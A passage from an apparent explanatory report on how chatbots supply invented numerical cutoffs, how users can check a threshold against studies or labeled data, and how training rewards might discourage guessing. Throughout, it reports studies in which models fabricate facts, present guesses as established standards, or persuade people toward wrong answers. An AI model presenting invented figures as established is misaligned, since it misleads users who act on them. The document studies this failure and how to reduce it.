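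Citations can raise trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions in March 2024 and rated how much they trusted each reply. Each reply had zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted replies with citations more. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one.

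Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 replies that included them, or about 10%. They had less trust in the replies they checked, but the experiment can't show whether checking reduced their trust or whether they checked because they already had doubts.

In ordinary conversations, chatbots often appeal to evidence without showing it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 368,644 replies that contained a checkable claim or recommendation, from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Of these replies, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% included a web address. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the saved conversations don't always preserve sources that the user could see. A phrase like "the standard cutoff" similarly suggests that evidence exists without giving the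 user a source to check.

Users asked for support or disputed the reply in 28.7% of cases. This is far from blind acceptance, although the collections contain only conversations that people chose to share. The figure includes questions such as "Are you sure?", which only prompt the same model to answer again. It omits users who checked a claim elsewhere without mentioning it.

### Little chance to learn from mistakes

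In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that whether people stop trusting a chatbot after it has misled them a few times depends on whether they discover the mistakes. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

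When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust an assistant more if it had a good record. It persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for an assistant that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the assistant that had been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had been wrong 48%, but the difference was not reliable. People evidently could not tell a good assistant from a bad one by its arguments alone.

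Feedback did not always protect people when they felt unsure. The last conversation in the first experiment was about a question on which the participant had little confidence. Even after feedback had shown the assistant to be wrong four times in a row, it still persuaded people in 61% of these conversations. However, the assistants were trying hard to persuade, and short written hints worked much less well than conversations, so a chatbot that merely states a cutoff may have less influence.

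People often get little feedback on whether a cutoff works. If the programmer's tool merges two different articles, one of them disappears, and she may not find out until somebody looks for it. Similarly, a bank learns that its fraud filter let a fraudulent payment through only if a customer reports it.

Even people who notice errors don't necessarily lose trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their experience of hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, while 31% reported a significant loss. Some of those who lost trust had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one. These figures are self-reported, and unchanged trust may be sensible for someone who was already cautious.

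### A cutoff settles the matter

A cutoff has some appeal for the programmer even if she doesn't believe the number is right. The software can apply it automatically, so she doesn't have to read the likely pairs of articles and decide about each. She can also cite it when someone asks why two articles were merged.

The historian Theodore Porter examined the public authority of numbers in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). *Book review* (2024) explains that people generally consider decisions based on explicit, quantitative methods better than judgment calls, but that Porter denies that a field's use of such methods shows that the field is mature. In *Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter argues that private or unspoken knowledge works best within close-knit groups, while explicit, impersonal rules suit outsiders. He puts the use of numbers in science and bureaucracy mainly in the second category.

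Porter's example of a close-knit group is high-energy physicists. According to *In Numbers We Trust* in Issues in Science and Technology, they depend less on formal objectivity than on detailed knowledge of one another's reliability. Two editors who have worked together for years could similarly rely on each other's judgment when merging help articles. A tool that deletes articles by people in other departments needs a rule that strangers will accept, and "the score was above 0.85" sounds more impartial than "they looked alike to me".

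The number can serve this purpose even if the programmer privately doubts it. It also hides the value judgment behind any cutoff. A colleague could ask her to defend a number she had chosen herself, but when she gets it from a chatbot and calls it standard, nobody in the company appears to have made a choice.

Porter's evidence comes from the history of institutions, so applying it to chatbot users is another inference. It suggests that people will accept an invented cutoff more readily when they expect to have to justify a decision to outsiders. But accountability could also have the opposite effect. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

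## How to check whether a threshold has a basis

The programmer with the help articles can't tell from the number 0.85 whether anyone tested it. Without data of her own, her strongest check is to trace the number to a study. Asking the chatbot more questions is quicker, but she would learn more about the chatbot than about the cutoff. To learn whether 0.85 works on her articles, she has to test it on them.

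### Tracing the number to a study

If the chatbot gives a reference, the first step is to check that it exists. The next is to find the number in it, because real papers often don't support the claims they're cited for. If the paper took the cutoff from an earlier one, the last step is to trace the cutoff back to either a study that applied it to cases whose status was already known or an official body that set it.

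A study that supports the cutoff should describe its population and reference standard and report the sensitivity and specificity at that value. The reader can then compare the study's cases with their own. The study also has to use the same measurement as the reader, since two embedding models can give the same pair of documents quite different scores.

The programmer might find the framework for generating benchmark questions, which is a precedent for using 0.85 but includes no measurements on help articles. The study that chose 0.5 to 0.6 after counting real duplicates has a much better basis for its cutoff, but that basis applies to test questions and training text.

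Finding the source of a cutoff can show that it has a basis and which people it applies to. A failed search is weaker evidence that the cutoff has no basis, because the study may use another name for the measurement. The failure counts for more if the chatbot called the number "the standard", since real standards are easy to find. For example, anyone can confirm the 126 mg/dL cutoff for fasting glucose in a minute.

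### Changing the circumstances

The best cutoff depends on prevalence and on how harmful each kind of error is, so a user can ask the model for a cutoff, change one of these factors, and ask again. If high scores point to the condition, the cutoff should fall when the condition becomes more common or a miss becomes more harmful. In the earlier artificial example with two bell curves and equally harmful errors, raising the prevalence from 1% to 10% lowers the best cutoff from 3.30 to 2.10. The size of the change depends on how scores are distributed, which users seldom know, so they can usually check only its direction.

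Some cutoffs apply to an estimated probability instead of a raw score, such as "investigate any payment with at least a 5% chance of being fraudulent". Such a cutoff should depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but not on prevalence, which the probability already takes into account. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 19 times, the cutoff should fall from 5% to 1%. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a numerically low probability can be a "high" risk if a miss is bad enough.

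*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, uses a more formal version of this check. It collects each model's estimates of the probability that a patient needs emergency care and its decisions about whom to refer. It then works out what relative weight on missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals would best explain those decisions, and measures how often the decisions fit that weighting. If the fit is poor, no single trade-off describes the model's decisions.

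A cutoff that moves in the wrong direction when the user says misses are more serious probably didn't come from weighing misses against false alarms. A cutoff that doesn't move is also suspect, unless an official body set it. For example, a chatbot should give 126 mg/dL as the diagnostic cutoff for diabetes however worried the patient is about a missed diagnosis. A cutoff that moves in the right direction has only weak support, because a chatbot told that misses are serious can lower 0.85 to 0.80 without any data about either value.

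### Asking about something that does not exist

A user can also invent a score, ask for its cutoff, and see whether the chatbot supplies one. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) did this on a large scale with names instead of cutoffs. They recombined parts of real terms and titles into new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any information a model gave about the remaining 62,411 names was almost certainly made up.

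Six small open models treated an invented name as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. On a smaller set of invented terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so 6% and 42% of the time, respectively. The test question should therefore have the same form as the real one, such as "What is the cutoff for this index?", because "Does this index exist?" is too easy.

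A model's behavior on invented names seems to be a reasonable guide to its behavior on obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rate for invented names correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real names, but only at 0.31 with the rate for common ones.

A user can turn the result into a likelihood ratio. Suppose a chatbot always gives a number when a cutoff exists. If it also gives one for nine out of ten invented scores, then getting a number from it multiplies the odds that a cutoff exists by only 1.1. If it gives one for only one in 20 invented scores, the odds go up 20-fold. The 20-fold figure is probably too high, because a real score with no cutoff is harder to recognize than a score that doesn't exist. Estimating the rate also takes more than a few questions, since a chatbot that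 declines ten times out of ten could still invent a cutoff for about a quarter of such scores.

The check has some traps:

- A chatbot may decline nearly everything. Some of the models that did best on invented names also declined more often on common real ones, so the user should include a score with a well-known cutoff.
- The invented name has to be new. Once a name is online, a chatbot can find it and repeat what the page says, as happened with bixonimania.
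- Web search can make a chatbot look more careful than it is. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps models decline, probably because an invented name returns no matches. A rare real score may return a few pages, and the chatbot may then make up the rest.
- Warnings change the result. When Omar and colleagues used a prompt designed to reduce errors, the share of replies that elaborated on an invented medical detail fell from 66% to 44%. A user who adds a warning to the test should add it to the real question too.

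A chatbot that passes may still include a false statement in its reply. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies in which models had declined to answer and found false information about something related in 11. A chatbot could correctly say that it has never heard of an index and then give a baseless cutoff for a similar one.

### Asking again

Repeating the question takes little effort, but each attempt needs a new conversation. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation can lead the chatbot to defend its earlier answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of the four options on multiple-choice questions. Only one option could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. When the user had proposed the answers, the totals were between 135% and 243%, depending on the method. When the answers appeared to be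 the model's own, the totals were between 198% and 315%.

If the replies vary widely, the chatbot is probably not recalling one established figure. The variation could also come from competing real cutoffs, such as those for cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease. In that case, the chatbot should be able to give the population for each cutoff, and the user can look up the studies behind each one.

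Getting the same threshold each time you ask a model proves much less than getting different ones. Some tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single number when asked for a random integer, and a model that did this with cutoffs would repeat an invented one almost every time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how misleading agreement can be on difficult questions with known answers. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family science and mathematics questions, repeating each question 50 times, and collected 265,000 answers. In 77% of the results on the four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

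For every combination of model, prompt and subject, answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, though the correlation between agreement and accuracy was never above 0.6. A few of the questions may also have had faulty answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they were. The problem isn't limited to one company's models. In a smaller test on 48 of the science questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

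Numerical estimates can also be stable across runs but uninformative. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. Estimates from separate runs correlated at about 0.77, but they were barely better than chance at separating the steps learners got right from those they got wrong.

### Asking another model

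A second opinion is valuable when the second adviser makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with a formula. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' written verdicts, 2.1% pass both, about four times as many. At worst, the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, and 5% pass both.

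Picking a model from a different developer helps little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

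Better models may not solve the problem either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors coincided. Ding also found shared errors between models from different companies, though on very few questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them.

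These studies gave the models only a few possible answers. Two models that can choose any cutoff have more ways to differ, so a match on 0.85 is less likely to be a coincidence than a match on a multiple-choice answer. But both models may just have learned the number from the same blog posts. Disagreement is more useful, because it shows that at least one model is wrong or that the question has more than one answer.

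Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They give a model two opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If the model agrees with both, one of its answers must be wrong. The programmer could ask in one conversation whether 0.85 is too high for merging help articles, and in another whether it is too low. If the chatbot answers yes both times, its answers about the cutoff are unreliable. The test would not catch answers that are consistent but wrong.

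The second model is more useful for finding a study than for giving an opinion. If it finds one, the programmer can read the study and no longer has to rely much on the model.

### Asking for a range

The width of a range that a chatbot gives may mean very little, even though "0.80 to 0.90" seems more honest than 0.85. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true answer with a stated level of confidence, from 60% to 95%. The questions all had numerical answers and came from finance, medicine and a test of general knowledge. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the right answer.

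| Confidence requested | Finance | Medicine | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 16% | 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 18% | 61% | 68% |
| 90% | 19% | 60% | 68% |
| 95% | 21% | 60% | 67% |

A range meant to be 95% certain should be much wider than one meant to be 60% certain and should contain the answer more often, but neither was true of the model's ranges. Its 60% ranges in medicine were well calibrated only by accident, because about 60% of its ranges contained the answer whatever confidence level the researchers requested. Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the width of a range and the confidence requested. Correlation is a crude measure here because some answers are single digits and others are in the billions, but the flat rates in the table support the same conclusion.

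Asking GPT-4o mini to improve its ranges made them worse. When given three of its earlier ranges for a medical question and asked for a new one, it produced a range that contained the answer only 51% of the time. Merging the three into one range covering all of them raised the rate to 71%, simply because the merged range was wider.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found a similar pattern in rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. The researchers could correct this by measuring how far the model's ranges missed on questions with known answers and widening later ranges accordingly, but nobody has such questions for cutoffs.

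Both studies used small models that are now old. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and found that they were still too confident on average. They were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. A question about the cutoff for an obscure score is presumably difficult.

If no validated cutoff exists, a range has no true value to contain, however wide it is. A very wide range can still be a useful sign that the chatbot has no basis for a particular number.

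### Matching numbers to records automatically

Software can do part of the source check. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* describes a protocol that Aivin Solatorio designed at the World Bank for chatbots that answer questions from a database. It works in four steps:

1. A search program finds the relevant records. Each has an identifier and states what was measured, for which place or thing, when, the value and the unit.
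2. The language model writes its answer and attaches a record's identifier to each number it takes from the database.
3. A separate program compares each number with its record under a fixed policy. The policy may require an exact match, or it may allow rounding, equivalent forms such as "K" for thousands, or a small difference if the text says "about".
4. The program that displays the answer puts a mark on the numbers that pass and a warning on those that fail. A number without an identifier appears without a mark, even if it is correct.

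The model can't add a mark by writing "verified", because the display program ignores anything the model writes about its own numbers. Whether a number passes depends largely on the policy. If the policy allows rounding to whole numbers, the misremembered 6% for Philippine growth would pass against the World Bank's 5.7%, as long as it carried the right identifier.

The protocol would stop a chatbot from passing off an invented cutoff as one from the database. It does not guarantee that the database is right, and Solatorio doesn't claim that it does. Suppose the programmer's company stores its data-cleaning guidelines as records, and one of them gives 0.85 as the cutoff for duplicates. The company copied this value from a colleague's settings, and nobody tested it. If a chatbot quotes 0.85 from the record, the number still gets a mark, because the mark certifies only that the number matches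 its source, not that there is evidence for it.

The verifier also compares only the number, so a cutoff measured in people over 60 would keep its mark in a sentence about 30-year-olds. It can't check a phrase such as "well above the accepted cutoff", which Li and Liu would call covert-implicit, because the phrase contains no number. And if the model often omits identifiers, many correct numbers will appear without marks, and users could learn to ignore the marks.

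A database of cutoffs could store and display the population, reference standard, sensitivity, and specificity for each value. Users would then have most of what they need for a source check, but someone would first have to do the studies.

### Testing the cutoff on labeled data

The programmer can test the cutoff of 0.85 by having two editors decide which pairs of articles are duplicates and then checking which pairs the cutoff flags. If the editors find 50 duplicate pairs and the cutoff flags 42 of them, its measured sensitivity is 42/50, or 84%.

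Another 50 pairs would probably give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the result is: if people repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true sensitivity. A good formula for small samples, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

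where p is the measured share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.84 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 71% to 92%. The cutoff might miss 8% of duplicates or 29%, and the programmer can't yet tell which. Flagging 168 out of 200 would give the same 84% with an interval from 78% to 88%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many cases.

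The formula assumes that the 50 pairs are a fair sample of all the duplicates. If the editors find them by looking through the pairs with the highest scores, they will miss duplicates with low scores and overestimate the sensitivity. It is better to pick articles at random and have the editors search for duplicates by topic, without seeing any scores.

False alarms need at least as much attention. If she has 3,000 articles, they form about 4.5 million pairs, so a cutoff with 99.9% specificity would still flag about 4,500 pairs that are not duplicates. The easiest way to gauge the problem is to read a random sample of the flagged pairs and count the mistakes.

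If 0.85 does badly, she will want to try other values. She should choose the cutoff on one part of her labeled data and measure its sensitivity and specificity on another, because the cutoff that looks best on one set of cases does so partly by luck. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) follows this practice with models that answer yes or no about medical images, selecting cutoffs on one set of images and testing them on a different set. It found that a cutoff of 0.5, which is equivalent to taking whichever word is more probable, was often not the best choice.

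Tuning a threshold doesn't always improve accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) chose a cutoff of 0.58 for an automatic grader because it gave the highest accuracy on the training data, 81.5%. On the panel of answers that the paper used to compare graders, that cutoff gave 78.9% accuracy, slightly below the 80.1% with a plain 0.5. The difference is small, but it couldn't have been found from the training data alone.

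If the programmer changes the cutoff after seeing the test result, she has used the test sample to choose the new value and needs fresh pairs to measure it. Pairs that share an article should also stay in the same part of the data, or the test will contain text that influenced the choice.

### Letting a model propose and data decide

Labeled data also make a model's guesses safer to use, because you can throw away the bad ones. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) built a system that works this way to predict which company founders would succeed. They showed GPT-5.2 the profiles of 60 successful and 60 unsuccessful founders and had it write 30 rules as short computer programs. One rule picks out founders who had already built a company with at least 200 employees.

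Ordinary software then applied every rule to 4,500 founders, 9% of whom had succeeded. To survive, a rule had to meet three conditions:

- The founders it picked out succeeded more often than average.
- The difference was statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05.
- It applied to between 1% and 50% of founders.

The paper reports that 19 of the 30 rules passed (63%). The researchers then told the model how its rules had done and which founders they had failed to separate, and asked for 30 more. This time 21 passed (70%). Across both rounds, a third of the model's proposed rules failed when tested against data.

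The screening was looser than it sounds. Of the five second-round rules the paper lists as best, four apply to fewer than 1% of founders, so the 70% evidently counts statistical significance alone. The most impressive, about cybersecurity experience, applies to only about 17 people. Even if all 30 rules in a round were useless, one or two would be expected to pass the significance test by chance. The 4,500 founders also included those whose profiles the model had seen, and the paper did not test the surviving rules on a separate group.

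Passing did not validate the particular numbers in the rules either. The rule about companies with at least 200 employees passed, and the founders it picked out succeeded 2.8 times as often as average. For a second-round rule that used 500 employees, they succeeded 3.4 times as often. Both results show that founders who have run larger companies do better, but not where the threshold should be. To choose between 200 and 500, an investor would have to compare them on new founders and decide how bad it is to miss a good founder compared with backing a bad one.

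The programmer could use a chatbot in the same way. It could suggest 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 as values to try, and it wouldn't need a basis for any of them, as long as she chose between them by testing each one on her labeled pairs.

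## What training can do to discourage invented thresholds

The programmer with the help articles can test 0.85 on her own data, but many people who get a cutoff from a chatbot never will, so it would help more if chatbots invented fewer cutoffs. No study appears to have trained a model specifically to do this. Researchers have instead used factual questions with known answers, where they can count how often a model guesses.

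### How much guessing varies

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models independently of their developers, runs a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. It measures whether a model recalls facts and whether it abstains when it can't. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 unpublished questions, which models answer without searching the web. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula for guessing:

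hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out right answers, so it shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Among leading models in autumn 2026, it was lowest for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some wrong answers may be falsehoods the model learned rather than guesses, but that could hardly explain a gap between 4% and 59%.

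The guessing rate can change quickly between one company's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% to 51% when OpenAI moved to GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often. These changes suggest that training can affect how often a model guesses, but they don't show which part of the training was responsible, because successive models differ in many ways at once.

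The rate also depends on the questions. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and 4% a month later. Between the two measurements, the firm removed questions that were public or too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed.

Whether a low rate makes a model better depends on how much harm an error does. The table shows results per 100 questions, calculated from the firm's published figures with some rounding.

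| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | about 30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | about −90 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most answers right and narrowly beats Gemini 4 Argon when the penalty for an error is one point. With a nine-point penalty, a user would do far better with either Gemini model.

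The firm includes this test in its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. That looks like encouragement to guess, but the arithmetic works the other way. If a is the share of questions a model gets right and h is its hallucination rate, answering one more question raises its ranking on average only if the chance of being right is above

1 / (2(1 − a) + (1 − h))

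For a model that gets 65% right and has a hallucination rate of 50%, this is 83%. So at least one prominent ranking now discourages guessing on part of its material, although it still scores a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam simply as right or wrong.

### Stating the cost of an error

Ordinary scoring rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. Under this rubric, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t points, and a wrong answer earns 0.

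Suppose a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, and t is 0.75. Answering earns 0.40 points on average and abstaining earns 0.75, so the model should abstain. It should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. The same rule follows from giving 0 points for abstaining and subtracting L = t/(1 − t) points for an error. In the example, L is 3, and answering earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average.

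Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know whether the scores would lead a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each question twice and submits the first answer if it judges that the two agree. Otherwise, it abstains.

Each cell shows the score without the safeguard, then the score with it. The net score subtracts a point for each error.

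| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

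On ordinary questions, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it reduced accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. When the rule was stated, the safeguard improved every score. The accuracy scores are not quite comparable, though, because when errors carried no penalty, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

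Simply stating the penalty also helped. Without any safeguard, Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models were still overconfident when wrong answers were penalized more heavily. Kalai and colleagues told them that abstaining would earn 75% credit in one run and 90% in another. In nearly every case, the models abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. On the equivalent penalty scale, where a model that always abstains scores zero, all four scored below zero without the safeguard. This means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right in the first run, and fewer than 90% in the second. A chatbot told to give a cutoff only if it is 90% sure is therefore likely to answer too often.

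This experiment changed the instructions and the scoring but left the models unchanged. Kalai and colleagues reasonably expect developers to train for whatever the main benchmarks reward, but they did not train a model on open rubrics. They also acknowledge that users rarely state how confident an answer should be, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

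### Rewarding honest confidence

Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence along with each answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A right answer with full confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with full confidence scores −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

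If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is largest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains by stating its true confidence and, because p² grows with p, by finding a better answer.

The proof by Damani and colleagues covers penalties with an upper limit, such as the Brier score. Forecasters also use a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong forecast approaches 100%. With that penalty, a model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would get a higher reward by giving an answer it could tell was wrong and stating zero confidence.

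The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For some questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs containing those facts. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. Calibration error was 0.37 after training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 after training with the new reward, with almost the same accuracy. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions not used in training, though less completely.

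With the paragraphs removed, the model had to notice that it lacked the evidence, which makes this experiment unusually relevant to cutoffs. But each question still had a right answer, which the grader knew.

This reward also doesn't teach a model to withhold a number. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average if the model states 5% confidence, which is still slightly above zero. A guess labeled with low confidence is honest, but the label helps only if the user sees it.

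### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* (Zhepei Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward values instead: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining only when p is above 50%.

The training method has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the average for that question. If none of the answers is right, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from the question. A three-valued reward scores an abstention above a wrong answer, so when the other answers are wrong, training makes abstaining more likely. This only works if the model already abstains sometimes, because training can only reinforce answers the model gives.

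Wei and colleagues report that, across four sets of knowledge questions, their reward reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The improvement held for models from different families, whether or not they had documents to consult.

The three-valued reward trains a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and this fixed bar is a weakness when the question asks for a cutoff. A model with a 60% chance of giving the right cutoff for a serious disease would be trained to answer, although most patients would probably want better odds. A larger penalty for errors would raise the bar, and an open rubric would let it vary with the question.

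Miao and Kearns (2026) changed the training examples instead of the reward in *Hallucination, monofacts, and miscalibration*. They deliberately miscalibrated small models by repeating as little as 5% of the examples, which reduced hallucination by up to 40%. The result supports the theory that a calibrated text predictor must make some errors on rare facts. The experiments used simple models and artificial data, so they are weak evidence about chatbots.

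### When there is no right answer to reward

All these rewards require a grader that has the right answer, and many questions about cutoffs have no correct number. A developer could use "there is no validated cutoff" as the right answer, but only after somebody had established that for each question.

A model trained only on answerable questions might learn to abstain when its confidence is low, but Wagner's experiments suggest that low confidence is a poor sign that no cutoff exists. The safeguard that compares two answers can also miss an invented cutoff, because the answers agree if the model gives 0.85 every time.

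A reward suited to cutoffs would have to depend on more than whether the number matches an answer key. The following proposal appears to be untested.

| Reply | An established cutoff exists | No established cutoff exists |
|---|---|---|
| The established number, with its source and population | Full credit | Not possible |
| An unsupported number, presented as standard | Penalty | Penalty |
| A number labeled as a guess, with a way to test it | Small credit | Partial credit |
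| "There is no validated cutoff", with a way to derive one | Penalty | Full credit |
| "I don't know" | No credit | No credit |

If several cutoffs compete, full credit would require the main ones and the reason they differ.

The credit for a labeled guess has to stay low, or the model will label everything as a guess. Suppose a labeled guess earns g, a correct established cutoff earns 1 and a false claim of an established cutoff loses L. Claiming that a cutoff is established then pays only when the chance of being right is above

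(g + L) / (1 + L)

If L is 3 and g is 0.2, the bar is 80%, compared with 75% if a guess earns nothing. (These values only illustrate the formula. A developer would have to choose them by deciding how harmful each error is.)

Software could open the cited document and look for the number, but a person or another model would have to decide whether the document's population matches the question. Compiling the questions would be harder. Experts would have to confirm that each score in the second column has no cutoff, and they could miss a study or have to change the answer key when a new one appeared.

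The mix of training questions also matters, because if nine out of ten had no cutoff, a model could do well by denying that any cutoff exists, even real ones such as 126 mg/dL for fasting glucose. Developers could generate unlimited questions about invented scores, but a model might then learn to recognize invented names instead of missing evidence. More arithmetic training is no substitute for these measures, since calculation exercises did not restore restraint in Li and Liu's financial models.

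### What restraint costs

A model that abstains more also withholds some right answers. Artificial Analysis found that, on the earlier version of its test, Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% of questions correctly, 13 points less than GPT-6 Astra, but the two had almost the same net score. Some of the gap in accuracy may reflect what the models know rather than how readily they guess.

Kalai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-5-mini with and without an instruction to guess. The instruction cut the share of SimpleQA questions the model declined from 63.2% to 1.5%. Right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while wrong ones rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The model gained about one right answer for every ten new errors, so users had missed few right answers when it declined more often.

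Training a model to withhold uncertain numbers could do more harm with cutoffs than with facts such as birthdays. A birthday that is off by a day is wrong, but a slightly different cutoff can work nearly as well as the best one. For a programmer who has to enter some number anyway, a value labeled as a starting point is more useful than a refusal.

Artificial Analysis (2025) distinguishes between factual information, which a model should never make up, and tasks such as coding, where an attempt that might fail is useful. A cutoff can be stated as a fact or offered as an attempt, so training should penalize a model for presenting an invented 0.85 as "the standard cutoff" but not for suggesting it as a value to try on labeled pairs.

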